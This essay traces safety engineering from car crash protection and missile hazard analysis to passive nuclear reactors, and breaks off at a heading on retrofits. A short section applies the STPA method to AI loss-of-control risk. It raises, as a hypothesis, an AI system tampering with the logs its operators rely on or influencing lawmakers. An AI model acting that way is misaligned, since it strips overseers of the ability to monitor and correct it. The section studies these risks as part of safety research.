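In a crash at 50 kilometres an hour, a passenger's head that stops within 5 centimetres against a steel dashboard decelerates at about 200 times the acceleration of gravity. A belted passenger, who slows with the car while its front crumples by 60 centimetres, decelerates at about 16 times the acceleration of gravity.

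In February 1949, a bus hit the golfer Ben Hogan's new Cadillac head-on and pushed the engine and steering column through the driver's seat, according to *A History of Vena Cava Interruption to Treat Pulmonary Embolism*. Hogan survived because he had thrown himself across his wife's lap, which he could do only because the car had a bench seat and no belts. Escapes like his made it easy to believe that a belt would trap the driver, but they also showed the danger of a rigid steel column pointed at the driver's chest.

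### Measuring what the body can stand

Hugh DeHaven, an American inventor, survived a plane crash while training as a pilot in the First World War and came to believe that the cockpit's design had caused his injuries. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Hugh DeHaven*, he published an influential paper in 1942 on people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. He found eight cases by collecting newspaper clippings and calculated the forces involved. He concluded that the body can briefly withstand about 200 times the force of gravity if the force acts across the body rather than along the spine. A dashboard's edge is much more dangerous because it concentrates the force on a few square centimetres of skull.

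In a 1970 account reproduced by AAAM (2021), a society for automotive medicine, the physician William Haddon recalled that everyone except DeHaven thought at the time that safety was only a matter of preventing crashes. DeHaven thought people could often survive them. According to Gangloff's *Safety in accidents* (2013), DeHaven founded a research project on plane crashes in 1942 and another on car crashes in 1953, and lobbied manufacturers to use the results.

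John Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, used himself as a test subject. In December 1954 he rode a rocket sled at about 1,000 kilometres an hour and stopped in 1.4 seconds, with a peak deceleration of 46 times gravity. He recovered. Researchers later widely used his data on human tolerance, according to *Development and Validation of Dummies and Human Models Used in Crash Test*.

Ignorance explains part of the delay, but waiting did not end that ignorance. DeHaven's study needed only newspapers and some arithmetic, so people could have done it in 1913. Few had studied crash injuries because they were already sure that drivers were the problem. As late as 1941, health officials objected to crash injury research on the grounds that no two people were alike.

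Some people also already understood how crashes injured car occupants. In the 1930s two physicians, Claire Straith and C.J. Strickland, were urging carmakers to fit seat belts and padded dashboards, according to *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries*. A surgeon who repaired facial injuries could work out which parts of the car had caused them without rocket-sled tests.

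### Whether safety sold

Ford acted on the research in its 1956 models, which had stronger door latches and a deep-dish steering wheel that kept the end of the column further from the driver's chest. Lap belts and a padded dashboard were optional. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and much of the industry concluded that safety didn't sell.

The sales figures are poor evidence for this. Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955, before the safety campaign, and by a wider margin. The two makes differed in styling and engines too. Supporters of the package said that buyers had ordered the belts and padding faster than Ford could supply them.

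Carmakers still had some reason for doubt. In 1956 there was one road death for every 1,700 registered vehicles, so most buyers could expect never to need the protection they were paying for. They also couldn't tell which cars would protect them better, because nobody published crash test results by model. A company that spent money on a stronger door could therefore expect few extra sales from it.

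In 1959 Volvo took the risk of introducing the three-point belt, which holds both the chest and the hips. Its designer, Nils Bohlin, had previously worked on aircraft ejection seats. Volvo let other carmakers use the patent, so they could copy a good belt for the price of the parts. From then on, the main obstacle to adoption was incentives.

Crash protection faced a less serious obstacle than the one that delayed railway couplers, where one company paid and another company's brakemen benefited. A driver who bought a seat belt protected himself. But to want one, he had to imagine crashing, and salesmen didn't want customers to think about crashes.

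In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader accused carmakers of leaving out protection they knew how to provide. General Motors had detectives investigate his private life, and its president apologised before a Senate committee in March 1966. Road deaths had risen by 40 percent in five years. That September the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law and let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. The first standards took effect in January 1968 and covered seat belts, door locks and steering columns that collapse to absorb energy.

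### Airbags in court

Airbags took even longer. John Hetrick invented a compressed-air version in 1953. In the 1960s Allen Breed developed a crash sensor that set off a chemical charge to fill the bag in under 30 milliseconds, according to *Motor Vehicle Safety*. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, and by 1976 studies had found that airbags saved lives. American law did not require them until the 1998 model year.

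Regulators, carmakers and insurers spent much of the delay in dispute. In the early 1970s the government tried to require automatic protection, meaning either an airbag or a belt that fastens itself. In 1972 a federal court sent the rule back because it did not specify the test dummies precisely enough. A later version was due to take effect with 1982 models, but the Reagan administration cancelled it. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found the cancellation arbitrary, remarking that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag. Congress ended the dispute in 1991 by passing a law that specifically required airbags.

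Litigation therefore worked in both directions. Carmakers used it to delay the rule, and insurers used it to bring the rule back.

Some of the industry's caution was reasonable. Early airbags inflated hard enough to kill a child or a small adult sitting close to them, and NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths to them between 1990 and 2008. Carmakers had warned of this danger during the dispute, but two decades of delay did not solve the problem. The airbags that reached most buyers in the 1990s were still dangerous in this way, and engineers redesigned them after the deaths began.

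### How long a new feature takes to spread

The standards applied only to new cars. Suppose owners replace a fifteenth of all cars each year, and an old car is no more likely to go than a new one. If every new car has a certain feature, the share of the fleet with it after *t* years is

1 − (14/15)ᵗ

Half the fleet has the feature after about 10 years, but 95 percent has it only after about 43.

In practice, people scrap old cars first. If every car lasted exactly 15 years, half the fleet would have the feature after seven and a half years and 95 percent after a little over 14. A real fleet falls between these extremes. In 2012, 14 years after front airbags became compulsory, 95 percent of American cars had them, but makers had fitted them to many cars before they were required.

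Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid. In 2012, the first year every new American car had it, only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road did.

### Lives saved

The US traffic death rate fell 80 percent, from 5.50 per 100 million miles in 1966 to an estimated 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*. Crash protection can't account for the whole drop, since the rate had already been falling for decades without it.

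In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), NHTSA statistician Kahane tried to isolate the effect of the vehicles. He took his figures for how well each feature works from the agency's earlier studies, which typically compared vehicles built just before and just after a model gained the feature.

His example begins with 1,000 drivers killed in head-on crashes between vehicles with 1960 equipment. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have cut the deaths by 12.1 percent, to 879. Adding three-point belts would have cut those by 42 percent, to 510, and adding airbags would have cut the remainder by 25.3 percent, to 381.

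Kahane works backwards from recorded deaths. If 381 people died in modern cars, for example, he estimates how many would have died without airbags, then without belts as well, and then without safer steering columns. If that total is 1,000, the three features saved 619 lives.

The method gives a total of 613,501 lives saved from 1960 through 2012 when applied to the national record of fatal crashes and extended to the years before that record began. Seat belts account for more than half. Kahane calls part of this reasoning "a leap of faith" because nobody can identify the individual survivors. The total also assumes that people would have driven just as much, and in the same way, in more dangerous cars.

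He also divided the fall in the death rate between vehicles and everything else, such as better roads, better medicine and less drunk driving. For people in cars and light trucks, deaths per mile fell by 81 percent from 1960 to 2012. Safer vehicles reduced the risk to 44 percent of its 1960 level and everything else reduced it to 43 percent, which together give

0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19

The largest gain came from getting people to wear the belts they already had. Lives saved per year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, as states, starting with New York in 1984, began to require belt use. An earlier attempt to make people buckle up had failed. Many 1974 models would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts, and drivers hated this so much that Congress banned the requirement the same year.

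Kahane's tables also allow a rough estimate of how many people died because of the delay after 1956. If the 1968 standards had begun 12 years earlier, and had prevented the same percentage of deaths in each year after they started as they actually did, they would have saved about 22,000 more people between 1960 and 1967 alone. This estimate is probably too high, since engineers still had to develop some of the equipment, including the collapsing steering column.

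### Peltzman's objection

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers who feel safer take more risks. He fitted a statistical model to death rates from before the 1966 act, using factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the share of young drivers, then used it to predict later deaths without regulation. Total deaths after the act were about what he predicted. He concluded that the standards had saved some people inside cars, but that riskier driving had killed about as many others, including pedestrians.

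Some drivers surely do take more risks in safer cars, but they would have to change their behaviour a great deal to cancel out the whole benefit. If a car halves its driver's chance of dying in a serious crash, the driver would have to have twice as many serious crashes to end up no safer.

Kahane's method mostly measures who survives once a crash has happened, so it can't show whether safer cars led people to drive more riskily. But his division of the death rate into vehicle risk and everything else provides a partial check. His index of vehicle risk fell from 87 in 1983 to 44 in 2012. If riskier driving had cancelled that gain and nothing else had changed, the index for everything else would have risen from 51 to about 101, but it fell to 43. Better roads, medicine and drink-driving laws could have hidden some extra risk-taking, but to hide a full offset they would have had to more than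 halve the risk by themselves.

In 2003, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this more directly by comparing American states that had passed belt laws at different times. They found that belt use reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign that people drove less carefully. But belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA had assumed, so Kahane's total may be somewhat high.

### Recalls that reach every car

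Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis, can fix safety problems in its existing cars by updating their software, without waiting for the cars to be replaced. In May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving and began sending out new software on June 16. By June 29, all the affected cars capable of driverless operation had it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

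The speed depended on ownership as well as software. Waymo owns every car in the recall, so it had no other owners to notify. Hyundai also had a software fix, to prevent thefts of its cars, but it had to reach millions of private owners.

The repair was less successful. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. A November recall covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and the only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways.

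Waymo had a similar problem with cars that passed school buses while children were getting on or off. In November 2025 it took 12 days to update all the affected cars to stop this. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

The three-point seat belt took decades to reach most drivers, but it worked for nearly everyone who wore it. Waymo can deliver a repair in two weeks without knowing whether it is the right one. That difficulty is closer to DeHaven's than to Ford's. But unlike anyone in 1966, when 94 million vehicles were already on the road, Waymo can stop the dangerous kind of driving while its engineers look for a better repair.

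## How missile programmes learned to look for hazards before accidents

Waymo learned about its trouble with closed lanes from cars that were already carrying passengers. Aircraft designers of the 1940s and 1950s worked in much the same way. They flew an aircraft until something went wrong, fixed the fault and flew again, a method known as fly-fix-fly.

Relying on accidents to reveal hazards failed badly with liquid-fuelled missiles. In the 1960s the US Air Force turned to hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, done before the system operates. The search can begin years before a design is finished, which counts against waiting to make AI safe. But it needs at least a rough concept of the system, and engineers relied heavily on known physics and past accidents.

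### Missiles without pilots

In *Missile Safety*, a RAND Corporation paper, Porch (1962) explained why missiles needed a different approach. A pilot can often make up for a faulty part and land the aircraft for repair, but a similar fault may destroy a missile. A missile also waits years for a single flight on which everything must work, so engineers had to find faults "before they occur even once".

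Repairs after an accident didn't always prevent the next one. When an Atlas missile blew up on its pad at ignition, the engine's maker concluded that a few engines were bound to explode. Workers rebuilt the pad and installed another Atlas, which also blew up. According to The Space Review, investigators then found an unexpected cause involving the engine's fuel-rich exhaust and the water that flooded the pad just before ignition.

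The Atlas F was stored in an underground silo, already fuelled with kerosene. Crews pumped in 18,600 gallons of liquid oxygen, at about −183 °C, only when they were launching the missile or rehearsing a launch. Strategic Air Command's *SAC Missile Chronology 1939-1988* records that four rehearsals between June 1963 and May 1964 ended in explosions that destroyed the silos. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) reports that the fleet had 71 missiles and had been fully operational for less than 18 months. A Titan I had also exploded in California in May 1962, and its launch complex did not become operational until March 1963.

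The Air Force issued its first requirement for system safety, as engineers came to call the new approach, in April 1962, more than a year before the first of the four Atlas F silos blew up. The Atlas F losses show why the requirement was needed, but they can't have prompted it. Leveson, an MIT professor, nevertheless presents early losses like these as the reason the Air Force took up system safety. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) attributes the change to general dissatisfaction with fly-fix-fly, and engineers had been arguing since 1946 that safety should be designed into aircraft.

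### From one missile to a standard

Under the 1962 requirement, ballistic missile contractors had to look for hazards from the initial design onwards, classify them, and submit their safety plans for approval.

Minuteman was the first weapon with a formal safety programme in its contract. The redacted Fletcher Committee (2016) report lists studies from July and August 1961 on preventing an accidental launch. The first Minutemen went on alert in October 1962, and the programme's director made system safety a contract requirement that autumn. The requirement came late for the first missiles, but only 20 were operational by mid-December, and the force was to grow to 1,000. As with microwave ovens, the safeguard came after the basic design but before most of the units were built.

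In July 1969 the Defense Department issued MIL-STD-882, a system safety standard for all the armed services that covers a system from concept to disposal. In 1977 version A added categories for how likely a hazard is. Version B dealt with software in 1984, and version E came out in 2012.

NASA set up a comparable programme only after a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts in 1967. Leveson writes that many of the engineers and companies came from the military programmes. NASA could have copied the Air Force five years earlier.

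### The order of preference

Analysts rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, then choose a remedy. The 1962 document already ranked the remedies in four steps, and the 2012 version of the standard has five. The table applies them to liquid oxygen in a missile silo.

| Preference | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the hazard | Use solid fuel, so that nobody has to load oxygen |
| 2 | Reduce it | Keep the oxygen and fuel lines far apart |
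| 3 | Add a safety device | Install a system that sprays water fog on fires |
| 4 | Warn people | Sound an alarm when oxygen builds up in the air |
| 5 | Train people and give them procedures | Teach crews when to open the pressure relief valve |

The highest-ranked remedies depend least on how people act at the time. A solid-fuelled missile carries no liquid oxygen to spill, but a procedure works only if people follow it under pressure.

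The Atlas F silos had fog systems, alarms and checklists. *LOX and RP-1* (Simpson, 2006), a missile veterans' account based largely on Senate hearings, describes how they fell short. At one silo the fog system never started because a water valve failed to open. At another the oxygen alarm worked, but the crew kept a relief valve closed when they should have opened it. Minuteman's solid fuel removed the hazard of loading propellant and let the missile launch faster.

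Removing a hazard can be cheap if somebody notices it early. Porch reports that builders had paved some launch sites with asphalt, which forms an explosive gel with spilled liquid oxygen. The scuff of a shoe could set off the gel. Engineers discovered this early in the missile programme, so they had to repave very few areas with concrete.

### A small fault tree

Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the fault tree in a September 15, 1962 study of Minuteman's launch controls. To build one, analysts start with an accident and work backwards through its possible causes until they reach parts with known failure rates. They join causes with an OR gate when any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate when all must occur together.

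Here is an invented tree for one rehearsal with liquid oxygen. The assumptions are that leaking oxygen always starts a fire unless the exhaust fan clears it, and that the fog system puts out any fire if its pump works.

- Fire destroys the silo (AND)
  - Oxygen leaks (OR)
    - A valve leaks: 0.01
    - A pipe connection is misaligned: 0.02
  - The exhaust fan fails: 0.01
  - The fog pump fails: 0.01

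P(leak) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.03

P(silo destroyed) = 0.03 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000003

That is three in a million if the failures are independent. They were not independent at Walker Air Force Base in New Mexico on February 13, 1964. While a crew was dealing with a suspected fuel leak, the squadron commander ordered them to switch off a power circuit called the "nonessential bus", which ran the exhaust fan, the fog pump and the pumps that cooled the diesel generators. A generator overheated and ignited fuel vapour. The fire burned through wiring, causing an oxygen valve to open, and the silo exploded.

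Suppose crews switch off that circuit during one leak in ten. The fan and the fog pump then stop together, and the chance of losing the silo is about

0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003

This is a thousand times higher, although neither the fan nor the pump has become less reliable.

An analyst can add the shared circuit to the fault tree only after thinking of it. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from 1963, set rules for the seven companies that built a later version of the Minuteman system. Each company analysed its own equipment, and an integrating contractor combined the results, with monthly coordination meetings. The analysis assumed random failures in a system "properly connected and properly operated". Trees drawn for the Atlas F under these rules would probably have left out the commander's order at Walker, and might have missed the misaligned oxygen connection that probably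 caused the fourth explosion, in Oklahoma.

### Evidence that it worked

It is hard to show that hazard analysis prevents accidents, because nobody can observe the accidents it prevented. The Air Force handbook compares two Navy fighters through 1981. The F-4, which had no formal system safety programme, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours, while the F-14, which had such a programme, had 5.77. According to the handbook, newer technology, different contractors and other differences could explain the gap.

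The contractor's part of the F-14 safety programme cost only about $5 million over ten years. But the early analysis did not prevent all retrofits, and the aircraft needed 66 safety changes between 1973 and 1982, at a cost of at least $110 million.

Individual discoveries are more convincing. A safety engineer working on the Pave Low helicopter found that a loss of voltage in a radar circuit would command the helicopter to fly at zero altitude without warning the pilot. Two other aircraft used the same system, and the Air Force quickly barred all three from certain low-level missions until engineers corrected the fault.

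Missile accidents continued too. The Titan II used propellants that could stay on board for long periods, so its crews no longer had to load liquid oxygen. This removed one hazard but introduced another, as Wildavsky would have expected, because the new propellants were toxic. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)* describes a leak at one site in 1978 that sent a poisonous cloud across a highway. Two years later the missile there exploded, killing an airman.

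### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson's main criticism of fault trees and similar methods is that they look for broken parts. She argues that accidents in complex systems can happen even when every part works as specified. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. As its legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors probably sent a signal that the software registered as a landing, so the software shut down the engines in mid-air.

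More reliable parts would not have saved the lander, and they can make an accident worse. A stronger tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure.

Leveson's alternative, an accident model called STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when the people, machines and organisations in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits. STPA, the hazard analysis based on STAMP, has four steps, shown here for the lander:

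1. Identify the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss is a wrecked lander, and the hazard is that the engines stop while it is still high above the ground.
2. Map who or what gives commands, and what feedback they receive. The software controls the engines and receives signals from the legs.
3. Look for unsafe commands. A command may be missing, given in the wrong situation, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. "Stop the engines" is unsafe during the descent.
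4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about. The software might mistake the unfolding of the legs for a landing.

Engineers could then have made the software ignore the leg sensors until the lander was near the ground, without needing a failure rate for any part.

Leveson is wary of probabilities in general. She argues that if engineers know enough about a design error to estimate its probability, they should remove it instead. That is good advice when removal means changing a few lines of software, but less useful when a team has hundreds of hazards that are expensive to remove and must decide which come first. Nuclear engineers, for example, still calculate the probability of a meltdown.

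STPA also takes a lot of skilled work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes this effort, rather than the method's value, as the main constraint, and examines using language models to do the analysis. That creates new hazards; for example, someone could tamper with the system description to steer the model's conclusions.

### STPA applied to AI

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted STPA for AI systems. Developers often can't explain how these systems work inside or say exactly what they can do. Interest has grown since. In March 2026 Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wrote after a STAMP workshop that engineers should stop waiting for AI to be safe and start building safe systems that include AI as one component.

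Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose agents help write its own code. They decided against fault trees, partly because people might lose control gradually, with no single event for a fault tree to start from. They gave no probabilities, since no catastrophe of this kind has happened. They also had to write their own description of how such a company is meant to operate, using safety frameworks and other public sources, because AI companies don't publish one.

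Even so, they found gaps that tests of the model alone would not reveal. The published rules named someone with authority to expand an AI system's use, but nobody with matching authority to restrict it. An order to stop an agent could also come too late if warnings reached staff slowly. The researchers could not check whether these problems occur at a real company, but the Hugging Face break-in a month later also followed warnings that OpenAI had been slow to act on.

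AI also presents a problem that missiles did not. *Engineering a safer world* (2026), an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that an AI system can act on the people and institutions that are supposed to control it. For example, it might tamper with the logs its operators rely on or influence lawmakers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether its framework would apply to AI at or above human level, and notes that there can be no evidence on this yet.

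### What carried over between designs

The order of preference spread from missiles to aircraft and spacecraft because it doesn't depend on what fuel a vehicle burns. According to the Air Force handbook, analysts made the first quantitative study of this kind in 1958 for the X-20, a crewed space glider. The X-20 never flew, but the approach stayed in use.

The technical details carried over much less. Rules for keeping liquid oxygen off asphalt were no help with the Titan II's propellants, and failure rates for relays don't apply to software. Leveson thinks even the fault tree suits the electromechanical systems of its time better than today's software. She also reports that NASA lost many of its effective system safety practices during years without a major new crewed spacecraft, so an organisation that postpones safety work may lose the people who know how to do it.

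Leveson estimates that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety while still working out the concept, requirements and architecture. LeCun is right that nobody can analyse a design before someone conceives it, but his own sketch of a planner, a world model and guardrails is already detailed enough for STPA. An analyst applying it would soon find the case of the factory cart that drives ahead because its world model wrongly predicts that the worker will leave. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed for a similar reason, because its software wrongly registered that it had landed.

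## Reactors designed to stay safe without power or operators

Missile engineers removed the danger of loading liquid oxygen by switching to solid fuel, but reactor engineers can't remove their main hazard, the heat that nuclear fuel keeps producing after shutdown. Some have instead designed reactors that shed this heat through gravity, convection and conduction, without pumps or operators.

Tests on working reactors show that a reactor can stay safe without power or operators, at least for the failures the engineers tested. But apart from one small research reactor of the 1950s, these designs arrived after utilities had built hundreds of plants that depend on pumps and electricity. Owners have had to retrofit those plants to make them safer.

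### Heat after shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which go on to split other atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons and can stop this chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and still give off heat as they decay. A common approximation for this decay heat, as a share of full power, is

P/P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

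where *t* is the time since shutdown and *T* is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. After a year of running, it gives 6.4 percent one second after shutdown, 0.9 percent after two hours and 0.4 percent after 36 hours.

The AP1000, a water-cooled reactor made by the American company Westinghouse, produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat at full power. One percent of that is 34 megawatts, enough to boil away 15 litres of water a second. If nothing replaces the water, the fuel eventually melts.

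Most nuclear plants cool their reactors with pumps, which run on electricity from the grid or diesel generators. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the grid connection to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and its running reactors shut down as intended. The diesel generators started, but a tsunami flooded them less than an hour later. Three reactor cores melted over the following days.

### Degrees of passivity

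The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defined the vocabulary in *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). A passive component needs no outside power, signal or force to operate. The agency distinguished four categories, from the most passive to the least:

| Category | What the safeguard may use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | No moving parts or fluids | The metal casing around the fuel |
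| B | Moving fluids | Water that circulates because hot water rises |
| C | Moving parts driven by the process itself | A valve that opens when pressure in the pipe drops |
| D | An automatic outside signal and stored energy to start it | A battery opens a valve and water drains from a raised tank |

The IAEA warned that a passive system isn't necessarily more reliable than an active one. It also advised against calling a whole plant "inherently safe", because such a plant would have to be free of every hazard, including decay heat, which it considered impossible for reactors of a practical size. A plant can be inherently safe only against a particular hazard, just as a building with nothing combustible in it is safe from fire.

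Fukushima's oldest reactor illustrates the warning. It had a passive cooler that needed no pump, but the control system would close the cooler's valves to stop a leak if it detected a broken pipe. When the flood cut the power to the control system, the valves closed at least partly, and the cooler did little to protect the core.

### TRIGA

In 1956 a group at the American company General Atomics, including the physicists Edward Teller and Freeman Dyson, set out to design a research reactor that would survive even if someone suddenly pulled out all the control rods.

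The hydrogen in a reactor's water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium more readily. If the power jumps, the fuel heats up at once, but the water stays cool at first and keeps the reaction going. As Innovation Toronto's *The future of nuclear energy* explains, Dyson and Teller put half of the hydrogen into the fuel itself. When the fuel gets hot, this hydrogen stops slowing neutrons effectively, and the reaction dies down before it damages the fuel.

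The first TRIGA started up on May 3, 1958, according to General Atomics' *TRIGA® Advantages*. It ran at 10 kilowatts and later at 250. Operators could also deliberately pulse its power to more than 1,000 megawatts, and the fuel ended each pulse within milliseconds.

TRIGA's safety was fully designed in, since its designers made it a requirement before they had a reactor. The fuel solved the problem of a runaway reaction. The designers also had an easier problem than those of power plants, because TRIGA was so small that its decay heat was almost harmless. Two hours after shutdown, a 250-kilowatt reactor gives off about 2.5 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric kettle.

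### The EBR-II tests

EBR-II, an experimental reactor in Idaho, was large enough to supply electricity. It produced 62.5 megawatts of heat, and its core sat in a large pool of liquid sodium. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes two tests that the reactor's staff ran from full power on April 3, 1986.

In the first test they turned off the main coolant pumps to simulate a total loss of outside power, and bypassed the automatic shutdowns. The pumps took about 95 seconds to coast to a stop. The sodium in the core got hotter, the core's materials expanded, and more neutrons escaped instead of splitting atoms, which shut down the reaction.

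In the second test they stopped the flow of sodium that carried heat away to the steam generator. The pool warmed up, with the same effect. Engineers measure how strongly a reactor tends to speed up or slow down in units called dollars. Going from full power to zero at EBR-II would add 0.30 dollars, because the fuel cools, and each degree Fahrenheit of warming in the incoming sodium would take away 0.004. To shut the reactor down, the sodium therefore had to warm by

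0.30 / 0.004 = 75 °F, or about 42 °C

Neither test damaged the reactor. According to Argonne National Laboratory, which ran EBR-II, the temperature settled near its normal level within ten minutes.

The tests were less risky than accounts of "disabled" safety systems suggest. In the first, the staff kept a special automatic shutdown that would have acted if the core overheated, and a small auxiliary pump ran on a battery. In the second, the reaction slowed on its own so quickly that the staff could leave the normal shutdowns switched on. Over the previous year, they had also worked up from tests at a sixth of full power, comparing each result with a prediction before running the next test.

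They had good reason for caution, because EBR-II's predecessor, EBR-I, had partly melted in 1955 during an experiment with the coolant flow cut off and automatic shutdowns disconnected. Under some conditions, EBR-I's reaction sped up as the reactor got hotter, so sodium cooling did not by itself make a reactor safe. EBR-II's result depended largely on its metal fuel, which conducts heat well, and Planchon and colleagues expected much less favourable behaviour from the oxide fuel that most reactors use. They also found that a control rod moving out of the core during the first test could have overwhelmed the natural shutdown, so they cut power to the motors that moved the rods.

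Charles Till of Argonne contrasted EBR-II with Chernobyl in *The Integral Fast Reactor* (Till, 1987). The Chernobyl reactor exploded 23 days after EBR-II shut itself down, and both were being tested with safety systems switched off.

### China's pebble-bed reactors

The HTR-PM, a commercial plant at Shidao Bay in eastern China, uses the same idea. Helium cools its two reactors, which are fuelled with graphite balls about the size of billiard balls. Each ball contains thousands of uranium particles coated in layers of carbon and silicon carbide, which hold in radioactive material up to about 1,620 °C.

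The main safeguard is low power density, which POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* gives as 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre, about a thirtieth of that in an ordinary water-cooled reactor. Decay heat can therefore escape through the reactor's walls before the fuel gets too hot.

Engineers tested one reactor on August 23, 2023, and the other on September 1 (Dong 2025, *Featured article on Nature Communications*). Each reactor was producing 200 megawatts of heat when the engineers cut power to the helium blowers and the pumps that fed water to the steam generator. Both reactors cooled down without emergency cooling. The results appeared in *Joule* in July 2024.

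*The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by German reactor safety experts at GRS, points out that the control rods were inserted during these tests. The tests therefore showed that the reactors can shed their decay heat passively, but not that they can stop the chain reaction without the rods.

A Japanese test went further. Engineers at the HTTR, a 30-megawatt helium-cooled reactor, stopped the cooling at full power and kept the control rods out. JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) reports that power fell almost to zero in 15 minutes. About 14 hours later the reaction started again, because the core had cooled and a gas that absorbs neutrons had decayed. The reactor settled at about 1.2 percent of full power, with the fuel at roughly 800 °C. That is a safe state, but someone would eventually have to insert the rods to stop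 the reaction completely.

Low power density limits how big these reactors can be. If a core becomes twice as wide and twice as tall, it produces eight times the heat but has only four times the surface to lose it through. Dong gives about 200 megawatts of heat as the usual limit, so it would take 17 reactors to match one AP1000. Electricity from the HTR-PM costs about 20 percent more than electricity from China's water-cooled plants, though its developers expect mass production to close the gap.

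### The AP1000's 72 hours

Westinghouse took a different route with the AP1000. It kept the water-cooled core and changed how the plant cools it in an emergency. Westinghouse's *AP1000® Plant Passive Safety Systems and Timeline for Station Blackout* describes what should happen if the grid fails and the standby diesel generators don't start:

1. Within a minute, the control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction.
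2. At about two minutes, hot water from the core begins to circulate by convection through a heat exchanger in a large tank inside the containment, the steel vessel that encloses the reactor.
3. At about five hours, the water in the tank boils and fills the containment with steam.
4. At about six hours, valves open and water drains from a tank on the roof over the outside of the steel vessel. The steam inside condenses on the cooled steel and runs back into the tank.
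5. After 72 hours, operators start small generators and pump more water up to the roof.

The roof tank is an important reason for the three-day limit. If decay heat averages half of one percent of the reactor's full power over 72 hours, it can boil away about 2,000 tonnes of water. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* that after 72 hours such a plant may need active systems to refill the passive ones or take over their functions.

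The core of a plant like Fukushima's could start to melt within hours of a blackout, so three days is a great improvement, and it gives people time to bring pumps and fuel. But the AP1000's safety systems fall mostly in the IAEA's least passive category, because valves must open at the right moment. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, the electronic protection system and its battery-backed power supply are the most important systems for keeping the risk low.

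### How water-cooled reactors became the standard

Few early power reactors had these features. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, as Nuclear Engineering International notes. Reactors cooled by ordinary water won instead, although many considered them inferior. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan attributed their success largely to the US Navy, which had developed them early and at great expense for submarines.

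Cowan's explanation relies on increasing returns, meaning that a technology improves as more people use it. Suppose the first plant of design A costs $100 million and the first plant of design B would cost $90 million, and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10 percent. After eight plants, A costs

$100 million × 0.9³ ≈ $73 million

A utility choosing now will pick A, although B would have cost about $66 million if as many had been built. This is lock-in, and it happened without any individual buyer making a mistake.

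The Navy's needs also differed from a city's. A compact core suits a submarine, which has little space, but it has less surface through which to lose decay heat. Civilian plants kept the compact core, and their output grew to more than ten times that of the first American civilian plant.

Lock-in may not fully explain why water-cooled reactors came to dominate. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* points out that Britain and France backed gas-cooled reactors with graphite cores for 15 years and sold the last one in 1967. That backing gave the builders a fair chance to gain experience, so water-cooled reactors probably had some commercial advantages too. Those early gas-cooled reactors also differed in design from the HTR-PM. Cowan's argument explains how a safer design could have lost, but it doesn't show that one was ready.

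### Retrofits and who pays for them

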